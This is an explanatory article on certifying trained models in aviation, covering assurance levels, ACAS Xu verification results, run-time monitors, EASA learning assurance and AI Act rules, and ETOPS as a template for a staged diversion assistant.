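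Regulators set an assurance level instead of a failure rate, and the level determines how rigorously a company must develop and check the software. The levels run from E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, to A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements such as how many defects developers find. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's writers did not think the available methods gave trustworthy results.

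Littlewood and Strigini criticized an earlier version of the standard because, as they saw it, regulators demanded an extremely low failure probability, admitted that nobody could prove it, and accepted something less. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describes two groups of opponents. Some respected engineers think that assigning failure probabilities to design mistakes encourages self-deception. Others defend the existing rules on the grounds that measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ is infeasible.

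Their reply to the second group is persuasive. A substitute isn't adequate just because the measurement it replaces is infeasible. A careful process makes a program less likely to contain a serious mistake, but nobody has collected good data on how much less likely. If a method has produced ten satisfactory systems out of ten and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success on the eleventh is 11 in 12, far below the confidence required for a catastrophic failure condition.

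A rigorous development process checks software against its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. MCAS, for example, did what Boeing had designed it to do, and the worst mistakes were in the design and its assumptions about pilots.

This approach works even less well for a trained model, because engineers can't trace each part of its behaviour to a written requirement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have fitted machine learning into existing assurance processes up to level C, the level for major failures, in a few applications such as recognising runway signs. According to the paper, standard checking methods are insufficient above that level. EASA's answer is learning assurance, a planned set of steps to show that a trained model meets its requirements and works on unseen data.

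### How evidence loses its value

A failure rate describes a system under particular conditions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to state exactly what they claim, because no system is dependable under all conditions. For aircraft equipment, those conditions make up the operational domain. A diversion assistant's domain might specify the aircraft type, region, weather, available data and kinds of emergency for which the assistant is approved.

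Good performance inside the domain is weak evidence of good performance outside it. An assistant's record over western Europe, where a suitable airport is rarely far away, does not show that it can choose well over Siberia. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers have no general way to convert a failure rate in one environment into a rate for another. A bridge builder can test a part under twice the expected load, but most software has no equivalent measure of load.

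Even inside the domain, a test may include too few cases of a rare condition to show that the assistant handles it reliably. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 correct recommendations, of which 20 involve volcanic ash. The overall error rate is probably below 0.03%, but for ash the same calculation allows an error rate of up to about 15%. The second figure is the relevant one for a pilot facing an ash cloud. EASA lists the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges for machine learning, and the same concern applies to test cases.

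Conditions can also change while the equipment stays the same. Terrain-warning systems built up much of their record when satellite positions were usually reliable. GPS interference is now much more common, so an old false-alarm rate may badly understate today's on some routes. Similarly, if many airlines adopt the same diversion assistant, it may send all their diverted flights to an airport that had plenty of room when only one airline used the assistant.

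Updates raise a harder question because the new version is usually meant to be better. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only long use without failure can rule this out. Salako and Muhammad discuss an earlier proposal to keep the old failure on the record after a repair and assume that the repair changed nothing. This is a sensible precaution for a small correction to conventional code, but it may not be cautious enough for a retrained model, since retraining can also change answers that used to be right.

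Accumulated flight hours can stop counting as evidence when the software, region or operating conditions change. An operator needs to record these details for each hour so that it can discard the hours that no longer apply.

### What simulation adds

Simulation can supply rare cases quickly and safely. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in their 2011 review that faster, cheaper computers have made very long test runs possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator behaves like the real world and whether the program that checks the results is correct, rather than whether there are enough cases.

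Research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, shows how much a large simulation can miss. Its lookup table took up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in about 3 MB, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Developers had assessed an early version of these networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran also simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, but with perfect sensors and starting positions spread evenly over the operating range.

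When the two aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07, so at least 93% of batches had none. A developer who ran one such batch would probably have seen no near-collisions. That result would have accurately reflected how rare the failures were among those encounters, but it would have missed the failures that Bak and Tran found by another method, some of them at speeds that never produced a near-collision in 150 million simulated encounters.

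### What engineers have proved about ACAS Xu

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for it because they are small and have an obvious safety purpose. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers. It picks one based on its previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That network then uses the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to choose between no turn and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

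Each unit in these networks either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. A proof therefore has to consider two cases for each unit, or up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations for one network. A program called Reluplex made the task manageable by ruling out large groups of combinations at once. Its developers used it to check ten properties, one of which requires the system to command a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

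Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, for a total of 186 checks. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) allowed programs just under two minutes per check.

Unlike sampling, such a proof covers cases that no tester thought of. But ten properties describe only a small part of what a collision-avoidance system should do. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) took a different approach and proved that the advice was stable in 177 regions of the input space, though in 52 of those it ruled out only certain wrong advisories.

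Arithmetic is also a problem, because proofs usually assume exact numbers, while computers round them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance. In principle, one program could prove a property, another could find a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules remove most of this ambiguity, but answers very close to a boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

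The most serious limitation is that the ten properties concern one advisory at a time. Collisions depend on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran included that movement by starting from near-collisions (aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation) and working backwards second by second to see whether the networks could have led the aircraft there from outside the system's range. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, to keep the number of possibilities finite.

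The search assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the network's advice, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, but it still usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. The same encounters led to near-collisions with the original, unrounded networks. In one encounter, the drone was already moving clear of a faster aircraft behind it, and the network turned it back into that aircraft's path.

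Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe for one pair of fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. When they let both speeds vary, the proof succeeded only after they restricted the drone to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than airliners normally cruise. The result shows that a network can satisfy useful properties and still fail at its main job. It doesn't show that the finished ACAS Xu is unsafe, because the networks were an early research prototype.

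Newer work calculates how likely a violation is instead of checking whether one exists. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability that ACAS Xu networks violate one of the ten properties. A probability is closer to what a safety assessment needs, but it depends on assumptions about how often each kind of encounter occurs.

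### Monitors that hand over to a simpler system

Engineers can also accept that a model will sometimes be wrong and limit the effects of its mistakes. A run-time monitor checks the model as it runs and hands over to a simpler, verified system when something looks unsafe. Auto GCAS works in much the same way, but it monitors a pilot instead of a model.

Christensen and colleagues at DLR use a closely related design, the Safety Net, for simplified versions of ACAS X. They train a network to reproduce the complete lookup table, then run it on every entry and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the equipment checks this small table of exceptions first and uses the network only if the table has no matching entry.

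In the best configurations, the network gets at least 97% of entries right. The network and exceptions together take up nearly a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal advisories, and more than ten times less for vertical ones. The combination always agrees with the original table at the points the researchers checked, but this check gives no guarantee for an aircraft between those points. An earlier version of the method covered whole regions instead of points, but only for a more restricted set of encounters.

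This design works because a table of right answers already exists, and it is only as safe as that table. No such table exists for diversions, so a monitor would have to apply general rules, such as requiring a long enough runway and enough fuel.

A monitor that hands control from the main system to a simpler one must recognise a problem early enough for the simpler system to deal with it. Checking the aircraft's fuel only on arrival, for example, would be too late. The monitor must also avoid needless handovers, which could outnumber the useful ones if the main system rarely fails. It may also share the main system's blind spots. If both use the same outdated wind report, both may approve the same dangerous runway. Suppose the main system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the monitor catches 99% of unsafe outputs in testing. The rate of uncaught errors is 1 in 100,000 only if the monitor does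 equally well on the errors the main system actually makes.

Even an imperfect monitor can reduce how much evidence the advice needs. With the engine out, the monitor could use conventional formulas, which engineers can check thoroughly, to reject any airport where the landing distance, fuel or crosswind was outside limits. The assistant might still send the flight to a crowded airport or one with no hotels, but it would be much less likely to send it somewhere it couldn't land. If this reduced the harm of following wrong advice from 1,000 times that of a needless override to 10 times, the pilot could reasonably defer after about 3,600 correct cases instead of 360,000. The monitor and the weather and aircraft data it relies on would then have to meet the stricter requirement.

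## What do regulators require before a system gets more authority?

A diversion assistant that has given 3,600 correct recommendations in a row still needs regulatory approval before it can guide an airline crew. The aviation authority separately approves the equipment, the airline's procedures for using it, and the crew's training. Automatic landing in fog, for example, needs all three approvals. Once the equipment is in service, the authority keeps monitoring it and can restrict its use or withdraw approval.

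| What the authority controls | What it examines | Example for a diversion assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Whether the design does its job safely in the stated conditions | What the assistant shows when a weather report is missing |
| Operator's procedures | Whether the airline can use it safely on its own routes | When the crew must check a recommendation with the dispatcher |
| Crew training | Whether pilots can use it and cope without it | Simulator sessions in which some recommendations are wrong |
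| Continued safety | Reports and data from service | Whether the advice gets worse after an airport closes a runway |

Giving the assistant more authority raises these questions again. If its maker wants it to turn the aircraft instead of waiting for the pilot to do it, the safety assessment has to cover a turn towards the wrong airport. The airline has to decide when crews may leave the function on, and pilots have to practise stopping it.

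Regulators can also miss problems that no single approval covers. Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX relied on pilots to counter MCAS within seconds, but the pilots' manual didn't mention MCAS.

The authority's main power over equipment in service is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to modify an aircraft, limit its use or stop flying it. This power is useful only if the authority learns of a problem. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect misuse, unexpected behaviour and data drift, a gradual shift in incoming data away from the training data. It also suggests settling what documents, test evidence and audit access the authority will need.

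### How learning assurance works

In conventional development, engineers break an aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system and program, then test the finished parts against them in reverse order. They draw this process as a V. A trained model doesn't fit at the bottom of the V because nobody writes a requirement for each of the numbers it learns. EASA therefore adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W.

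Suppose one part of the diversion assistant predicts the crosswind at an airport forty minutes ahead. Its developers would go through roughly these steps:

1. They state what the model must do, the airports and weather it must handle, and how large an error is acceptable.
2. They collect old weather reports and the winds that followed. They check that the records are correct and cover the stated conditions, then divide them into sets for training, tuning and final testing.
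3. They train several versions and use the tuning set to choose one.
4. They test that version on the final set, which it has never seen. They also check that a tiny change in a report doesn't make the prediction jump.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, often by shrinking it or using less precise arithmetic.
6. They test the converted model in the actual equipment, and check that they have evidence for every requirement.

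The last two steps are necessary because conversion can change the model's outputs. Results for the ACAS Xu networks similarly showed that outputs close to a boundary could depend on the software running the network.

For the fourth step, EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data. In one simple version, a developer tests a finished model on *n* independent cases. The chance that its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than *ε* is then at most *e*^(−2*nε*²). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured rate, the developer needs about 15,000 cases, or about 1.5 million for a tenth of a percentage point. This bound requires more cases than the earlier calculation, which assumed a run without mistakes, because it holds for any measured error rate.

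The bound also assumes that the test cases come from the same conditions as real flights, so developers have to define the operational domain carefully. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's latest draft describes this definition as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. Knowing that a flight was inside the approved conditions is weaker evidence than knowing which rule produced an answer, but it may be the best evidence available for many trained models.

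Turning a description of the flight into requirements for a network is still difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from DLR, argues that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on this step. An applicant might know, for example, that the assistant must work "in winter over northern Europe" but not which combinations of wind, snow and missing reports the data must contain.

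### What the human-factors objectives add

Besides learning assurance, which covers the model, Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper has a separate group of objectives for the people using it. These cover explanations, teamwork between the pilot and the system, interface style, pilots' errors and system failures. Which objectives apply depends partly on the AI level. For example, a virtual co-pilot at Level 2B needs an arrangement for sharing tasks, but a system that only displays information does not.

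EASA also wants the system to record data for monitoring safety in service and helping investigators after an accident. For a diversion assistant, a useful record would include the recommendation, the information behind it and what the crew did next. With only the recommendation, an airline couldn't tell whether the pilot had checked it or just accepted it. Even the full record might not show this, because much of a pilot's checking leaves no trace in the equipment.

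A trial that includes wrong recommendations, as the simulated Hamburg closure did, would give an applicant better evidence of how pilots will behave than a description of even a well-designed display.

Issue 02 requires a further ethics assessment, covering matters such as data protection and accountability. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites an EASA survey in which 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one AI scenario. That figure includes anyone who rejected just one of several scenarios, so it is poor evidence of general opposition to AI in aviation.

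### Which assurance levels a trained model may have

A system's assurance level depends on the harm a failure could do and is separate from its AI level. A system that adjusts the cabin lighting by itself could have a low assurance level, while one that only advises a pilot could have a high one if bad advice might cause a crash.

In 2024, EASA set these initial limits on airborne equipment:

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
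|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| B | Hazardous | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| C | Major | Accepted | Not accepted |
| D | Minor | Accepted | Accepted |

In supervised learning, developers give the model examples with the right answers, such as photographs with the runway marked. In unsupervised learning, the model looks for patterns in unmarked data. EASA justified the limits by pointing to a lack of operational experience and to objectives that nobody yet had an accepted way to meet.

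Under these limits, a trained model wouldn't be accepted as a diversion assistant if a crew might follow its advice to a runway that is too short, because the worst effect is catastrophic. An applicant could argue for a lower level because the pilot would check the runway length first. But a pilot who defers to the assistant removes the safeguard that justified the lower level.

Engineers can also lower a component's assurance level by adding an independent safeguard. For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, industry practice can allow level C for one component if an independent one meets level A. That would suit the design with a simple, verified monitor that rejects any airport whose runway is too short. However, Issue 02 says that developers should not reduce the assurance level of items inside an AI component. Read strictly, this means the monitor cannot justify a lower level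 for the trained part, even though such monitors are one of the more promising ways to contain its mistakes.

EASA said it would revisit that restriction as experience grew. Caution was reasonable at the start, because a monitor can share the model's blind spots. But a permanent ban would remove much of the incentive to build a good monitor.

### How EASA applies guidance before the rules are ready

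The concept papers aren't binding, but EASA can apply them to a particular aircraft through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a feature that the ordinary specifications don't cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is one such condition. EASA issued it after receiving a proposal to build a trained neural network into an aircraft system, and based it on the specifications for small aeroplanes.

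The special condition requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the first concept paper and to plan development accordingly. EASA thought the existing specifications were inadequate on explainability and ethics. This approach lets a project start without waiting years for new regulations, but an early applicant has to work out with EASA what counts as enough evidence for objectives that few people have tried to meet.

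EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) confirms that the agency was already applying the papers to certification projects in this way. Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, later said the agency was working on several such projects and updating special conditions for large aeroplanes, according to CAPA. Airliners carry more passengers than light aircraft and face stricter safety targets, so a method accepted for a light aircraft wouldn't automatically be good enough for an airliner.

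### How the EU AI Act reaches the cockpit

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI don't apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends Europe's main aviation safety law so that the European Commission must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

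Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The experiments with pilots and students suggest that awareness alone is a weak protection, so EASA would need to require more than a warning in the manual.

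On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They cover AI Levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to extend them later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI. This first proposal would therefore not cover a cockpit assistant built on a large language model.

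The 2025 proposal is generic, and a second was due in 2026 to fit its requirements into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, including those for airworthiness, air operations and aircrew. A general requirement for human oversight is useful to an airline only once the operating and training rules specify what its crews must do.

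Regulators may write rules for equipment before they write rules for crews. EASA plans to handle the areas named in Article 108 separately from other affected areas. In its roadmap, the agency had expected the Act to affect rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but it did not list pilot training. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the roadmap only briefly mentions how machine learning could affect crew training. If the equipment rules do come first, regulators will have to avoid approving a system on the assumption that pilots have skills no training rule requires.

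The consultation was originally meant to last three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Ryan reported on 10 September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. EASA's official list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, doesn't show a second AI proposal either, though its newest entry dates from April 2026.

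The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude many neural networks from safety-critical work. EASA, by contrast, accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the black box fully, and expects them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

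The association's demand is easier to meet for inputs than for processing, and pilots seem to care more about the inputs. But an investigator or certification engineer might need to know how the system reached its answer, and a system that nobody can examine in detail is a poor candidate for the higher assurance levels.

The AI Act's timetable has also changed. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and the aviation safety law, and the National Law Review reported that the final version took effect on 27 July 2026. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for AI in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Neither date is a simple deadline for cockpit equipment,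 because its detailed duties come through aviation rules.

### What EASA's 2026 draft would allow

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper goes further than the formal proposal because it extends to Level 3. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. It is still draft guidance, so it does not permit manufacturers to remove a pilot.

EASA's announcement doesn't describe the conditions in detail. Besides remote and delegated oversight, the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports two changes that would affect how systems gain authority. Applicants could use service experience as evidence, including data from shadow operation. A system that makes flying safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its failures would normally require.

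Delegated oversight, in which a technical system replaces the human monitor, fits awkwardly with Article 14, which refers to oversight by natural persons. According to the blog, EASA designed both kinds of oversight to satisfy the article. One could argue that a person would still supervise the technical overseer, perhaps across many flights, or that aviation rules need only take the article into account. But if the overseer makes every decision to intervene and nobody can step in during the flight, it is hard to call the arrangement human oversight.

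The lower assurance level for a "net safety benefit" addresses a weakness in safety assessments, which normally focus on what happens if the equipment fails and give little credit for accidents it prevents. A system that would prevent ten crashes and cause one could therefore fail the assessment, even though rejecting it would result in nine more crashes. EASA acknowledged in a September paper that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but didn't mention lowering the assurance level there.

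According to the blog, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a fixed floor, and a special EASA board would judge each case. If EASA kept its 2024 limits, the change could matter most at level B, where a trained system whose failure would be hazardous is now barred. With a one-step reduction, that system might qualify for development at level C.

The case for a lower assurance level depends, as it did for Garmin Autoland, on whether a capable pilot is on board. An applicant would also need evidence of the benefit before approval, but the best evidence often comes from service afterwards. Shadow operation can help test whether the advice is accurate, but it can't show whether pilots would use it well. A board that accepted a promised benefit could therefore reasonably require the applicant to measure it in service, and to meet the higher assurance level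 if the benefit did not appear.

### The FAA's tool and EASA's teammate

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) includes avoiding the personification of AI among its guiding principles. The FAA wants developers to treat AI as a tool and to keep responsibility with the people who design and use it. EASA, by contrast, writes about human-AI teaming and describes its Level 2B as collaboration towards a shared goal.

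An examiner can license a human pilot after a limited number of tests because people who can handle an engine failure and an approach in bad weather usually have other abilities too, such as recognising an unexpected obstacle that they never saw in training. A trained model that passed the same tests might not recognise that obstacle. Calling the model a teammate could encourage regulators or pilots to treat the tests as sufficient and assume abilities that nobody had tested.

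EASA's language is still useful, because "tool" poorly describes the problem of coordinating a pilot and a virtual co-pilot. If the two can exchange tasks during a flight, designers have to decide how each keeps track of the other's tasks, and what happens if confusion over who has which task leaves the fuel unmonitored. EASA also keeps the human accountable at Level 2 and subjects the machine to equipment assurance, so it doesn't literally treat the system as another pilot. The FAA's wording seems safer for training and manuals, but EASA's human-factors objectives are useful whatever the system is called.

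The FAA and EASA agree on much of the engineering. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Regulators can approve a fixed model as an identifiable version, much like other software, but the developer of a changing model would need a way to show that it was still safe after each change. EASA's decision to begin with fixed models reflects the same problem.

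The FAA also recommends that developers begin with lower-risk uses and apply what they learn to harder ones. It plans to use the safety continuum, under which it requires less assurance for a small private aircraft than for a large airliner. A traffic detector might therefore enter service on light aircraft first, as an extra aid for a pilot who still looks out of the window.

The incremental approach works only if each step tests something that the next one depends on. Experience with that detector in light aircraft would help show whether it recognises other aircraft in rain or against the sun. It would be weaker evidence that the detector would work on an airliner, which flies faster and needs to detect traffic farther away. It would be weaker still as evidence for letting the detector steer, because a false alarm that only distracts a pilot could make an automatic system turn towards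 other traffic.

### Britain, ICAO and the industry standard

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has made its own decisions since the country left EASA after Brexit. Its 2024 AI strategy uses five broad principles from the British government, covering safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge decisions. These principles give certification engineers less direction than EASA's objectives do. However, the CAA has included EASA's 2022 special condition on machine learning in a consultation, with a cover page that directs readers to UK law. If both authorities used the same condition, applicants would not have to produce different evidence for each.

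ICAO requires pilots worldwide to follow collision-avoidance advisories, but it doesn't appear to have a comparable standard for approving trained models. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific directors, EASA offered common terms and questions rather than asking other countries to copy its framework, partly because countries in the region differ in resources and operations.

Authorities can therefore disagree about the same aircraft. One might accept a trained landing aid with a monitor, while another refuses to count the monitor as a safeguard. An airline could then have to switch the aid off on some routes or in some of its aircraft. Agreements between authorities can reduce these differences, but they work best when both sides have accepted similar evidence.

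An industry standard could supply much of that common ground. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been working jointly on one, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It is meant to describe how to develop aviation products that contain machine learning and how to gather evidence for their approval. The first edition focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

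A company that follows DO-178C, the existing software standard, knows broadly which plans, tests and records an authority will expect at each assurance level. Without an accepted equivalent for trained models, companies have to negotiate more of these requirements for each project. The joint standard was still a draft in 2025, after several years of work, and the September 2026 paper from EASA doesn't mention it. Even after publication, EASA and the FAA would each have to recognise it as an accepted means of compliance.

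### Which trained systems have approval?

Developers have flown trained systems for several years, but flight testing is separate from approval for ordinary service. In 2020, Airbus reported that an A350 had taxied, taken off and landed automatically using image recognition. The project involved more than 500 flights, about 450 of them to collect video. Pilots were on board during tests of the automatic functions, ready to take over.

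EASA also tried parts of its guidance on a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing, to see whether an applicant could meet the objectives. Like the earlier work on recognising runway signs, these projects helped EASA develop its method but were not approvals.

The known candidate closest to approval was a system for detecting other aircraft. CAPA reports that Soudain expected EASA might certify it in early 2026, with continued safety assessment in service. EASA doesn't appear to have announced the approval, and in September 2026 it still described assistance to aircrew as an application the industry was exploring.

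No trained system appears to have been publicly approved for a safety-related use in flight, at level C or any other level. Smaller approvals could have escaped notice, because authorities don't always publish certification details and manufacturers don't always advertise that a component uses machine learning. But no authority is known to have approved a trained model to choose a diversion airport and turn an airliner towards it. Under EASA's 2024 limits, an applicant would first have to show that a wrong choice could cause no more than a major failure.

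## How could deference be extended step by step, and withdrawn?

Regulators have already extended trust in aircraft engines step by step, and cut it back when the evidence changed. If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over an ocean, the aircraft must reach an airport on the other, so regulators limit how far away that airport may be. They relaxed the limit as engines became more reliable, under a system called ETOPS (originally "extended twin-engine operations").

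### How regulators lengthened the limit

In 1936, American operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were usable airfields at least every 100 miles along the route, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). A 1953 rule required routes to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport. Regulators now calculate that time assuming one engine is shut down and there is no wind.

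The dates in the table come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), and the shutdown rates come from the current rules. Both rates are in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

| Introduced | Maximum time from an airport | Main condition for the airline | Limit for the world fleet | Rate at which an airline must investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes | No minimum experience; first used in the Caribbean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
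| 1985 | 120 minutes | A year's experience with the aircraft and engine | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | A year of flights under the 120-minute limit | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | An existing 180-minute approval; North Pacific only, when the usual airports are unavailable | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2007 | More than 180 minutes | Mostly limited to particular regions | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The world fleet includes every aircraft with the same airframe and engine, whether or not it flies long routes. The FAA normally requires the fleet to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours of service before it will approve the combination, and that figure was still in its rules in September 2026. The limit of 0.05 at 120 minutes is temporary. The manufacturer must list corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02, and airlines must make those corrections.

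A stricter limit on the shutdown rate offsets the longer flight on one engine. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the remaining engine stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. At 0.01, the chance during a five-and-a-half-hour diversion is about 1 in 18,000. Both figures assume that the first failure does not make the second more likely.

The FAA has always required more than reliable engines. For example, the system that suppresses a cargo fire has to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. The agency also approves each airline separately, after at least one validation flight and a review of the airline's maintenance, flight planning and training. The aircraft's flight manual must state that approval of the design doesn't permit an airline to fly these routes.

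FAA rules require the airline to report an engine shutdown within 96 hours and then investigate the cause. If the airline's 12-month average shutdown rate exceeds the rate in the last column, it must also look for a common cause and submit its findings within 30 days. Under the FAA's *ETOPS reporting requirements*, manufacturers report on the world fleet every month, or every quarter if the agency agrees that the rate has stayed low enough.

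A high engine-shutdown rate doesn't automatically cancel an airline's approval, partly because rates fluctuate widely in small fleets. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so a single shutdown gives them a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet ten times larger could have seven shutdowns and stay below 0.01. The FAA therefore looks for the cause. If the airline's own maintenance or procedures are at fault, the agency can shorten the airline's limit or revoke its approval.

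### The cutback of 2018

In April 2018, the FAA reduced the ETOPS limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140, according to AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). Rolls-Royce had found that prolonged high thrust could make some compressor blades vibrate until they broke. After one engine fails, the crew normally runs the other at high thrust, so the first failure made a second more likely.

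The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) took effect on the day of publication, without prior public comment, and gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. A further directive, FAA (2019), limited 787-8s with other Trent 1000 variants.

Several of the engines had failed during the previous year, but the FAA acted on the newly discovered mechanism without waiting for the shutdown rate to cross a limit. The average rate could have looked acceptable until both engines stopped on the same flight.

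### Where the comparison with engines fails

Bad recommendations are much harder to count than engine shutdowns, because someone has to decide, for example, whether a crew should have diverted to Hanover. Even with shutdowns, airlines objected to counting cases in which the crew had not really shut the engine down. The FAA decided to count a shutdown if a pilot briefly cycles the engine's start control, even if the engine then runs normally, but not if the engine relights itself automatically. Pilots may also check advice less as they come to trust it, whereas their trust in an engine does not affect how often it fails.

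ETOPS approval no longer always depends on service experience. In 1994, the FAA set special conditions under which Boeing could get 180-minute approval for the 777 before it had carried any passengers (FAA, 2003). The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* contains a general version of this method, which requires a manufacturer to show that it has corrected relevant problems from earlier aircraft and to fly diversions of the maximum length. A mixed method requires most of the same tests and 15,000 engine-hours of service experience instead of 250,000.

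That shortcut is reasonable for an engine because engineers know a lot about how its parts wear, and can take it apart after a test to look for damage. They can't inspect a neural network in the same way, so the case for approving a trained diversion assistant early would be weaker.

### A staged scheme for a diversion assistant

The following illustrative scheme applies the ETOPS approach to an assistant that recommends diversion airports. It also draws on EASA's guidance and the experiments with pilots. No authority has adopted it.

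| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Pilot's task | Operational domain | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Tests on recorded and simulated diversions; proof that the assistant can't affect the flight | Decide as usual, without seeing the output | Any route with the necessary data | Interference with other equipment, or unreliable data |
| Optional advice | Review of shadow cases; simulator trials with right and wrong advice | Choose an airport, with or without the assistant | Aircraft, regions and emergencies that the shadow cases cover well | Pilots choose worse with the advice than without it |
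| Default advice | Enough correct cases for the harm a mistake could do; an independent check of runway, fuel and wind | Follow the advice unless there is a reason not to, and record the reason | Only emergencies with enough reviewed cases | Too many errors among accepted recommendations |
| Required compliance | Proof, for each named situation, that crews do more harm by delaying or improvising than by following the assistant's errors | Comply promptly unless that would clearly endanger the aircraft | A short list of situations | One harmful instruction from a design fault, or frequent use of the exception |
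| Automatic action with an override | The evidence for required compliance, plus trials in which crews stop wrong turns in time | Monitor the turn and stop it if it is wrong | Situations in which a crew may not act in time | An unwanted turn in service, or missed wrong turns in the simulator |

Pilots defer more to the system at each stage, and eventually they are required to comply with it. But the system gains authority only when it can turn the aircraft itself. Until then the pilot is in the loop, even if the rules leave the pilot almost nothing to decide.

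Default advice, which the airline tells pilots to follow unless they see a problem, needs stronger evidence than optional advice, even if the software is identical, because pilots will probably check it less. The independent check has to be working before the airline gives that instruction.

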